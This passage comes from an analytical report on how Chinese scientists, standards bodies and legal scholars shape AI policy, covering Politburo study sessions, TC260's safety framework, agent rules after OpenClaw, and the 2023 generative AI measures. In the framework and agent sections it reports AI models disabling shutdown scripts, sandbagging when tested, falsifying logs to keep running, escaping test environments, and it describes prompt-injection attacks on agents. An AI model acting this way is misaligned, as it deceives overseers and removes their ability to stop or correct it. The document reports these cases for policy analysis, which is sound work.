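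Lecturers told the Zhengzhou Evening News (2010) that senior leaders sometimes choose a lecture topic themselves. At other times, a team in the Party's General Office, which runs the leadership's daily business, picks one from current issues and submits it for approval.

The most detailed description of how Politburo group study sessions are prepared comes from *Xiaokang*, a Chinese magazine that interviewed General Office staff and participants in 2007. Tanaka Osamu (2007) summarised its findings in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕*. The General Office was in charge, and the Central Policy Research Office, the leadership's own policy staff, selected the topic. The relevant ministries formed working groups and nominated lecturers and scriptwriters, who began work once the General Office had approved them. Both offices had to clear the final script.

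Preparing a lecture usually took about three months. For example, Zhao Shukai, a government researcher, received an unexpected call from the General Office in the summer of 2006 and spoke to the Politburo that November. Lecturers did not always write their own lectures, and several groups sometimes competed to supply one.

China Digital Times translated a harsher account, in which lecturers prepared together in a hotel, ministries checked their drafts and officials told them what they could not say. The commentator Li Weidong heard this from a lecturer and repeated it online, and it is unverified. But the magazine also reported that ministries and central offices examine a lecture before the leaders hear it.

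These descriptions all predate the sessions on AI, and the procedure may have changed since. The lecturers have become more varied under Xi, and some sessions have had no independent expert. The Zhengzhou Evening News reported that in his first 15 sessions, leaders studied on their own twice and heard from each other or from other officials five times.

By 2014 a typical session lasted two hours. Two lecturers spoke for 40 minutes each, half an hour of discussion followed, and the General Secretary closed the meeting, according to Tanaka's 2014 summary of a report by Xinhua's website. Heads of ministries attended as well as Politburo members. Lecturers often offer "work recommendations" as well as explaining the subject, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*. This gives them a formal opportunity to propose policy.

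The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes, said leaders also use the sessions to signal to lower officials, build consensus among themselves, help carry out policy and improve their image. Agencies can later use a speech at a session to justify a regulation. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry and the CAC cited Xi's 2019 session speech in their guidance on blockchain, a technology for shared digital records, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

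Party organisations make their members study the results of Politburo sessions. *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly study guide for staff and students at Beijing Institute of Technology, made the official summary of the April 2025 AI session required reading. The optional reading included an article by Gao Wen on how to understand Xi's statements about AI. Gao had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018.

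### The sessions of 2018, 2025 and 2026

Only two Politburo sessions up to April 2025 were specifically about AI. The January 2026 session was about "future industries", a group of emerging technologies including quantum computing, nuclear fusion and robotics.

| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | State of AI and its trends | Development and supervision of AI | Future industries |
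| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT |
| Risk language in the summary | "Potential risks"; AI should be "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | "Guard against related risks" |
| Full text of Xi's speech | Not public | Not public | Published in June 2026; names technology going out of control |

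In 2018 Xi was mainly concerned with research, industry and China's place in global competition. According to DigiChina's translation of the summary, he also called for the "analysis and prevention of potential risks" and for more research on legal and ethical problems. He did not identify any risk that an AI system itself might create.

Another lecture that autumn, whose text is public, gives some idea of what officials could hear about AI risk. Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the Standing Committee of the national legislature. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) described a "devil camp" who consider AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He listed "loss of control over security" among possible social problems, along with the loss of privacy and of moral standards. But he thought general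 AI was still at an early stage, and he also warned of a speculative bubble. Gao may have told the Politburo something similar or quite different.

By April 2025, Xi was using stronger language about risk. He spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical standards. He also wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, as translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He repeated the 2018 phrase about safe/secure, reliable and controllable AI.

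Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the summary had a whole paragraph on safety, when such documents usually have a sentence or two. But Xi named no specific danger. Wagner and Zhou thought it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the Politburo had discussed frontier AI risks.

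Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence. She also thought the choice of Zheng, who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, suggested little special interest in these topics. Zheng was a natural choice for a session about putting AI to use. He founded a competition for intelligent vehicles that became a training ground for China's self-driving industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

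Toner's evidence about the summary is weaker than it looked in 2025, because the summary of the next session omitted several of Xi's remarks on risk. In that summary, published in January 2026, Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted to "guard against related risks", in the translation that accompanies CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Four months later, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* published the full speech in Chinese. In it, Xi calls for early action against new risks such as technology going out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data. He also repeats the April 2025 demand for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

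The earlier summaries may have left out equally specific remarks. Editors can also revise a speech before publishing it. *Qiushi* dates the text to the January session, but without a recording, outsiders cannot check that Xi used those exact words that day.

The wording does not prove that Xi had an AI takeover in mind either. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in a later DigiChina forum, notes that he was discussing future technologies in general, and that his first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically came in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai. The January phrase also belongs to a familiar kind of list, since Tan had put loss of control beside ethical and privacy problems more than seven years earlier.

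### Whether the lecturers persuaded the leaders

The order of events gives little support to the idea that scientists warned the Politburo at these sessions and Xi then adopted their concerns. All three lectures came after the leadership had taken a major decision on the subject. When Gao spoke in 2018, the government's AI development plan was more than a year old and he sat on the committee advising on how to carry it out. Zheng spoke nine months after the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight. In the January 2026 speech, Xi attributed his list of priority industries to an earlier plenum.

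Leaders also seem not to have chosen either lecturer because he had publicly warned about uncontrollable AI. Gao's paper on the subject appeared three years after his lecture, and Zheng's first known public warning came three months after his.

Yu is the exception, because he had publicly warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction in July 2025, six months before his lecture. But that warning was about misuse, and CAICT, the agency he heads, had recently given loss of control only "medium-low" priority. He would probably not have been the first choice of someone who wanted an expert to alarm the Politburo about losing control of AI.

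Xi's January speech has five ordered points and refers to earlier Party decisions, so he is unlikely to have composed it while listening to Yu. If a lecturer does affect such a speech, he or she most likely does so during the months of preparation, when the lecturer, the ministries and the leadership's policy staff are all working on the same subject. That influence would leave no public trace, and it would be hard to separate the lecturer's ideas from those of the officials who vetted the lecture script.

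The lectures are still more than ceremony. A decision to supervise AI leaves open how to do it, and a lecturer's work recommendations could influence that choice. Xi told the Politburo in January that leaders who do not understand new technology are like the blind men feeling an elephant, which suggests that he expects the sessions to teach them something. In *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*, a feature in the state newspaper China Daily, Wu, Jiang and Li (2011) claimed only that the lecturers' views influence policy "to some degree", which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

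The demand for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is the most specific safety proposal to come out of these sessions, so it is the best test of whether the lecturers influenced policy. Xi made it in almost identical words in April 2025 and January 2026, after lectures by two different people. According to Wagner and Zhou in the DigiChina forum, similar measures had appeared before Zheng's lecture, in the 2021 AI ethics norms and the national emergency plan revised in February 2025. If experts introduced this idea into official policy, the science ministry committee that wrote the 2021 norms is a more likely source than either lecturer.

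## Expert committees and standards bodies

Experts on government committees and standards bodies write official texts themselves, whereas a scientist who lectures to the Politburo depends on someone else to turn the advice into one. Outsiders can therefore compare the experts' words with what the authorities did next. But these experts are not independent, because an agency appoints them, guides their work and decides what to publish.

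### The science ministry's committee

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance in early 2019, with Xue Lan as chair. That June the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI". Most dealt with subjects such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. One was that AI should be safe/secure and controllable. In another, on "agile governance", the committee called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI in the future.

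The committee repeated what Xi had told the Politburo about control eight months earlier, but the passage on future AI went a little further than his general request to analyse and prevent potential risks.

In September 2021 the committee issued a longer text, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. It contains six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. On controllability, the committee wrote that people must be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and stop a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. Sheehan treats this passage as the forerunner of the leadership's later wording.

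In the preface, the committee says the norms respond to public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The freedoms it lists are mostly those of a person using a product. Gao Wen and his coauthors published their paper on uncontrollable artificial general intelligence in the same year, but the wording of the norms need not refer to a machine that resists its makers.

Neither document carries a penalty. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions followed with final rules on ethics review specifically for AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that examine AI projects before they begin, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", an exception the final version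 removed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second round of expert review. These rules let experts decide on individual projects, which may give them more practical power than they had when writing principles.

### Who writes the AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official list of AI risks comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC. TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework during the CAC's national cybersecurity week each year since 2024. Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026.

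The organisation in charge of drafting has changed. CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, organised the work on version 2.0. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in two CAC bodies for version 3.0, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies that Xinhua does not name. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, puts the number of contributing institutions at 26.

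Outside experts do take part. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the acknowledgments in version 2.0 include the technical organisations closest to the government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They consider the document a good guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. But the acknowledgments show only that an institution's staff contributed, not which sentences they wrote or which of their proposals the CAC turned down.

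Some passages clearly reflect the interests of the state and seem unlikely to have come from computer scientists, even if computer scientists might agree with them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists export restrictions by "certain countries" among the safety risks inherent in AI, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Version 3.0 includes the same item and, according to OhmyNews, an appendix on trustworthy AI whose principles include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

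Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 was writing mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They considered whether it was writing mainly for foreigners, because versions 1.0 and 2.0 came with official English translations and version 2.0 refers to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly.

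Diplomats have also used the Framework. When reporters asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun in September 2026 about American researchers' warnings, he cited version 3.0, which TC260 had released the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

### How the text on extreme risks changed

The table compares three subjects across the versions. The entries for version 2.0 are based on the passages that Sheehan and Singer quote. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of "open-weight" models, which the drafters usually call open-source.

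| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Puts human control first in a new appendix; proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations | Makes preventing loss of control one of five governing principles; describes current models that deceive testers or refuse instructions |
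| Weapons misuse | AI could help non-experts design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Extremists and terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems that retrieve information | Principles call for agreed rules on "catastrophic risks" and for preventing malicious use |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | Flaws spread and grow; criminals could more easily train "malicious models" | Users may remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |

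The treatment of loss of control has changed most. Version 1.0 lists it last under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order. The technical remedies for these risks are checks against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in important sectors, none of which are designed for a system that resists human intervention.

Version 3.0 describes such behaviour in the present tense. Its section on flaws in AI models says that a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation to finish a task. It also says that a model may get around safeguards, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples attributed to "industry reports". In one, users told models to shut down, but the models altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working. In another, models recognised that they were being tested and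 deliberately performed worse to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of their test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

This matters for expert influence because engineers can test for a technical flaw and try to repair it, whereas a standards committee can do much less about a future machine that becomes self-aware. TC260's version 3.0 says that the newer behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt a system, as well as the validity of safety tests.

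The drafters also kept the longer-term risk. In the preface to version 3.0, they write that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This closely resembles Zheng Nanning's warning at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and the 2021 paper by Gao Wen and his coauthors started from the same idea. But by 2026, AI researchers in many countries commonly discussed recursive self-improvement, so the drafters may not have taken the idea from either source.

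A smaller change concerns which harms call for prompt action. Version 1.0 lists harms to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and Version 3.0 adds harms to "human survival and development". Chinese officials rarely use such stark language in a technical document.

The text on weapons changed less. In an explanation of version 2.0 quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it "brought the existential risks that AI might bring" into policy considerations. He gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. Version 1.0 already included both, along with one of version 2.0's main remedies, which is to keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. Version 2.0 added detail about how someone might obtain the knowledge. In OhmyNews' reading,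 version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that dominate the American debate.

The drafters have had to address open-weight models while accommodating an industry that depends on them. In version 1.0 they wanted more open-source technology, partly to protect China's supply chain, and the only danger they mentioned was inherited flaws. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, but they found its remedy unsatisfying, which was only that assessment of how flaws spread "should be strengthened".

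Version 3.0 has more substance. It lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models, according to a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The drafters also criticize closed models, writing that outsiders cannot easily inspect their safeguards and users cannot adjust them. This is a reasonable technical point, and it also suits Chinese companies that compete with closed American models.

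### From framework to numbered standard

The Framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt its recommendations before they are required to. A recommendation becomes precise enough to test only when TC260 turns it into a standard with a number, a defined scope and technical requirements.

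In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which set out the existing and future standards that the Framework would need. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were among the first that TC260 completed. The main one, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a CAC regulation. It specifies how companies must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

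The labelling standards are weaker evidence that the Framework leads to domestic rules than Sheehan and Singer suggest. TC260 called for visible and hidden labels in version 1.0, but the CAC released draft labelling rules only days later, so officials must already have been working on them. TC260 was recording a decision that the regulator had largely made.

Risk grading is a better example, because the published framework came before the standard. Version 2.0 of the framework introduced a method for grading an AI system by how capable it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on the subject, and in April 2026 it listed grading first among its six priorities for AI safety standards. Version 3.0 has an appendix on grading principles. OhmyNews reports that it uses five levels, which each industry's regulators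 are to develop into their own rules. The experts who join the drafting group for the standard can affect where the lines between levels fall.

Ideas for standards can also come from companies. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance as saying that the alliance's members could pool their experience to write an association standard, which might later become an industry or national one. A company whose engineers helped write the association standard would have a head start in complying with the official one.

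### The AI safety working group

Until 2026, TC260 handled AI safety mainly through a group on emerging technologies that also covered subjects such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026, it announced a separate AI safety working group, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

His four vice-chairs all come from state technical bodies. Zhang Zhen is from CNCERT, and Wei Kai is from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Sheng Xiaobao is from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Hou Yuanwei is from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security.

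At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. He also wanted countries to explore recognising each other's test results. TC260's six priorities for the year, published four days later, were more conventional. They cover risk grading, companies' safety capabilities, AI services that imitate people, agents, safeguards against harmful output, and data protection. None explicitly covers loss of control or weapons, although work on agents and safeguards could include both.

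As chair, Zhou can therefore raise frontier risks, but he shares the leadership with agencies that already have urgent problems, such as cybercrime and leaked data. The group's plan for future standards could indicate how much influence he has. TC260 assigned WG9 to propose one, but as of April 2026 the January 2025 plan had not been updated to match version 2.0.

Much of the public English-language information about WG9 comes from Concordia AI, which has joined the group. Membership gives it good access to the work, but also a reason to regard the group as important.

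### What CAICT lists and what it has tested

A standard on dangerous behaviour is of little use without a way to measure it. CAICT, whose staff help to lead WG9, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. The original tests covered harmful content, resistance to deliberate attacks and safety in applications. On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which added three categories.

"Frontier safety" includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The other new categories are the use of AI in industries such as energy, finance and transport, and the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

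CAICT's published results cover far less. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other personal devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks. CAICT also does not name the models in its published results, which limits public pressure on their developers.

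Part of the difficulty is technical. CAICT acknowledged in a January 2026 report that defences for AI systems were still exploratory and that AI was harder to test than ordinary networks or data systems. Deception is especially hard to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for deception and self-replication in 2025, so Chinese researchers have methods that CAICT could try. Another reason for the delay may be that CAICT ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority.

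The gaps extend beyond extreme risks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told state television that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors (hidden means of access) in open-source components. He added that models' built-in safeguards also needed such testing, according to CNR. If officials cannot yet check these routinely, they are some way from certifying that a model will shut down when instructed.

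### OpenClaw and the rules on agents

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into an agent. Once a user installs it on a computer or rented server, the model can read files, browse the web and operate other programs. It spread rapidly in China in early 2026.

On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued an alert that some versions of OpenClaw carried "relatively high security risks". CNCERT gave a fuller warning in mid-March. It described prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, for example by leaking its user's data. It also warned that agents could misunderstand what users wanted and that plugins could contain malicious code.

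A week later the Ministry of State Security published the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster emblem. It mainly added a warning that the software could spread misinformation. These warnings reached far beyond specialists. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times, and the manual's title drew over a million views on another social network, according to Concordia AI.

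After issuing warnings, the agencies published instructions. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud companies and developers. TC260 released a draft guide covering every step from installing OpenClaw to removing it. An industry alliance began testing the cloud services that host OpenClaw, since a few large providers are easier to influence than many individual users.

TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents in general. The report identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the following one to two years. AI Safety in China found that it dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But the report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control.

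In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy document on AI agents. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

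The May document's demand for a human final say has a clear precedent in the experts' texts. Version 2.0 of the Framework stated eight months earlier that control systems should ensure that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". It is therefore plausible that the language passed from a technical framework into ministry policy. But the CAC guided the Framework and co-wrote the May document, so its officials may simply have used their preferred wording twice.

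China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, The Standard reported in mid-September 2026. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, said the national standard would be the first of its kind in the world. A standard on identifying agents, GB/Z 185-2026, is already available, according to OhmyNews, though the GB/Z prefix marks it as technical guidance.

TC260 built on this work in version 3.0, with an appendix on managing an agent from creation to retirement. Under the appendix, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk actions, and whoever retires an agent should cancel its credentials and stop any processes it left running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses an employee.

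### What drove the rules on agents

OpenClaw's popularity best explains the timing. The first official alert concerned particular versions of OpenClaw, and the warnings, the guides and the May document all came within about four months. But thirteen Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February, before OpenClaw became widespread. China was also already drafting a national standard on agent security and an industry standard for a common method of connecting AI models to other software. OpenClaw probably gave officials a reason to speed up work that specialists had already started.

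The security agencies had the most influence on how the government first defined the problem. The early warnings came from the vulnerability database, CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security, and described dangers these bodies deal with every day, such as faulty code, stolen data and harmful information. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan said that Chinese AI companies still spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on controlling content. He suggested that the Party might come to see AI-enabled cyberattacks as a threat as serious as uncontrolled content. If so, a warning about agents that break into computer systems is more likely to lead to a rule than one about artificial general intelligence.

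Scientists contributed practical security work of the kind a standards committee can use directly. Researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University reported a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supplied a fix. A team from Tsinghua University and the finance company Ant Group proposed security measures for each stage of an agent's use, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced a tool for checking installations. There is no public evidence that a scientist's general warning about loss of control prompted any of the official steps.

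Other Chinese research supports a more serious view of agents. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile tested ten leading models on tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. When shutdown seemed possible, agents sometimes falsified their logs and hid errors to keep running, according to AI Safety in China. The tests were artificial because the models had no honest way to finish the tasks, but they examined a risk that the first OpenClaw warnings had left out, that an agent might work against the people in charge of it.

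That concern became prominent in official statements only after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Standard reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, version 3.0 included the same behaviour among its examples. The drafters did not name the incident, but the similarity and timing suggest that an American company's failure did more to get this danger into the Chinese text than any single Chinese expert did.

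## Legal scholars and the making of AI rules

When the CAC regulates a technology, it usually publishes a draft for comment, then a final version. Anyone can compare the two texts and read what legal scholars argued in between. Internal reports and Politburo lectures leave no such record, so it is easier to check how experts influence binding rules than how they influence leaders' speeches.

The best example of legal scholars' influence is the 2023 regulation of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. Scholars criticised the draft, and the final version was much less strict. They have had less success with a general AI law. Two groups of legal scholars have drafted one, but China still has no such law.

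### How scholars take part in drafting

The CAC makes up for its limited expertise in AI by consulting widely. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. Some offer only general ideas, while others draft passages, sometimes as part of a formal "expert drafting small group" whose members the CAC does not always name.

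The choice of experts depends partly on which CAC bureau leads the work, because bureau heads tend to call on people they know, and some rely more on lawyers and others on engineers. Sheehan thinks the CAC's legal bureau drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, judging by where the CAC asked people to send comments. The cybersecurity coordination bureau seems to have drafted the rules on generative AI.

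Other CAC bureaus and then other ministries comment on a draft before the public sees it. After the public has commented, the CAC sends a revised version to the ministries again. Scholars can therefore influence a rule both before and after the first public draft, but comparing the published texts reveals only the later changes. The ministries can also undo scholars' changes in this last review.

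Even with good records, it can be hard to credit an idea to one person. Since 2022, companies have had to register algorithms that could influence public opinion. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry, nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. Sheehan found no earlier public call for one. But during the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and Chinese regulators already kept registries of websites and blockchain services. The CAC could have taken the idea from any of these.

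Sheehan has better evidence about the origin of the clause on food delivery workers. People who advised on the drafting told him that a 2020 magazine article had prompted it. The article relied heavily on the work of sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

### The draft and final rules on generative AI

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and accepted comments until 10 May. On 13 July, the CAC and six other agencies published the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August.

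The table compares the main clauses, using DigiChina's translation of the draft and the translation of the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and offering services to the public | Services to the public only; research and internal use are exempt |
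| Training data | Providers must "ensure" that it is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Unacceptable output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
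| Security assessment and registration | Every service offered to the public | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Addiction and over-reliance | Providers must protect all users | Providers must protect minors |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Up to suspension or termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of the service; no fine |
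| Issued by | CAC | CAC, National Development and Reform Commission and five others |

The change on accuracy mattered most to developers. Companies train language models on text from millions of websites and could not guarantee that all of it was true. The models also produce false statements of their own. Almost any chatbot would therefore have broken the draft rules, but a company can comply with the final text by working to reduce errors, even if its chatbot still makes some.

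A contributor to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* thought the stricter version of the rules might push Chinese developers to build much better tools for filtering data.

The Chinese wording of the draft's scope clause was ambiguous. It could cover all development of generative AI products, which is how DigiChina's translators read it, or only development that led to a public service. The final text adopted the narrower reading, which favoured researchers and companies. *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), said that the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden while a model was still in development. The exemption also reassured the many companies that wanted to use generative AI only for their own staff.

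The CAC gave up much less on political content. Providers must still uphold "Core Socialist Values", and they remain legally responsible for what their models generate. The CAC also added material that endangers national security or harms the nation's image to the list of banned content. Future of Privacy Forum's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* also lists some new duties, such as signing a service agreement with each registered user.

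### Who wanted the changes

The draft met what Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "unprecedented pushback" from Chinese specialists in AI policy. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments, many of which appeared in the final text. The requirements for accurate output and training data were among the most controversial, according to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*. Wang Ran, a legal scholar at Tianjin University, doubted that China needed another regulation, because the draft closely resembled the existing rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

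The CAC had asked for opinions, so none of this was dissent in the usual sense. Two days before the deadline, the state newspaper China Daily published *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023), in which three experts discussed the draft. Han Kun had also published an analysis of the draft with suggestions, according to the firm's later comparison of the two texts.

The CAC did not publish the comments it received, so *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) uses public statements by companies and lawyers to estimate what they had told the CAC.

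Companies wanted much the same changes as the scholars. Baidu had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft appeared, and would have struggled to guarantee that it was always accurate. Baidu and other large firms lobbied quietly for looser rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The government's economic planners probably did too. The National Development and Reform Commission had no part in issuing the draft, but it signed the final text second, after the CAC and ahead of ministries with more experience of regulating technology. The order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence in China. The final text also adds articles on sharing computing power and opening public data for training, which look more like the work of economic and technology ministries than of a content regulator. There is a precedent in the recommendation algorithm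 rules, where Sheehan attributes a clause against monopolies to the market regulator, which co-signed the final version but not the draft.

Economic conditions favoured all of them and gave leaders good reasons to go easier on AI companies whatever scholars thought. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and American export controls threatened their supply of advanced chips. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

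The case that scholars influenced these rules is stronger than the case that they influenced any speech by Xi. They publicly objected to particular clauses, and within three months the CAC and its partners had rewritten those clauses in the direction the scholars wanted. But companies and planners were pushing for similar changes, and nobody outside the drafting process can tell whose argument persuaded the officials. Scholars may have mattered most by supplying legal reasons and alternative wording for a change that more powerful groups already wanted.

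Zhang Linghan's best-known comment on the measures is an article praising the new rules. Its title is the Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The Carnegie Endowment treats the title as a summary of the change in policy, but the article appeared on 14 July, the day after the final text. It is good evidence of how a leading scholar justified the softer version, but it does not show that she brought about the change.

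### A lighter rule, and one that ignored extreme risks

In this case, expert opinion made regulation lighter. The scholars who influenced the measures were mostly concerned with whether companies could comply, and neither version mentions loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. The best-documented example is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that Chinese experts push the state towards stricter AI safety rules.

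The research exemption conflicts with the request by Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and their coauthors that outside auditors have access to the most capable models from the start of development. A company can train such a model and use it internally without being subject to the measures, as long as it does not offer the model to the public in China. People who fear that a model might deceive its developers or escape during testing would consider this a serious gap.

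The final text was also stricter in practice than on paper. Formally, companies only had to register their algorithms, but Sheehan found that regulators began to withhold acceptance until satisfied that a model was safe/secure, which made registration more like a licence. In October 2023 TC260 published a draft standard that required objectionable material to make up less than 4% of any training dataset and models to respond acceptably to more than 90% of sensitive prompts on subjects such as ideology and politics.

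These requirements were still demanding, but companies could meet them. The number of generative AI services registered with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

### The proposed AI law

Government agencies issued all the rules described so far, which cover particular uses of AI. Many scholars want the legislature to pass a general law that would apply to all AI.

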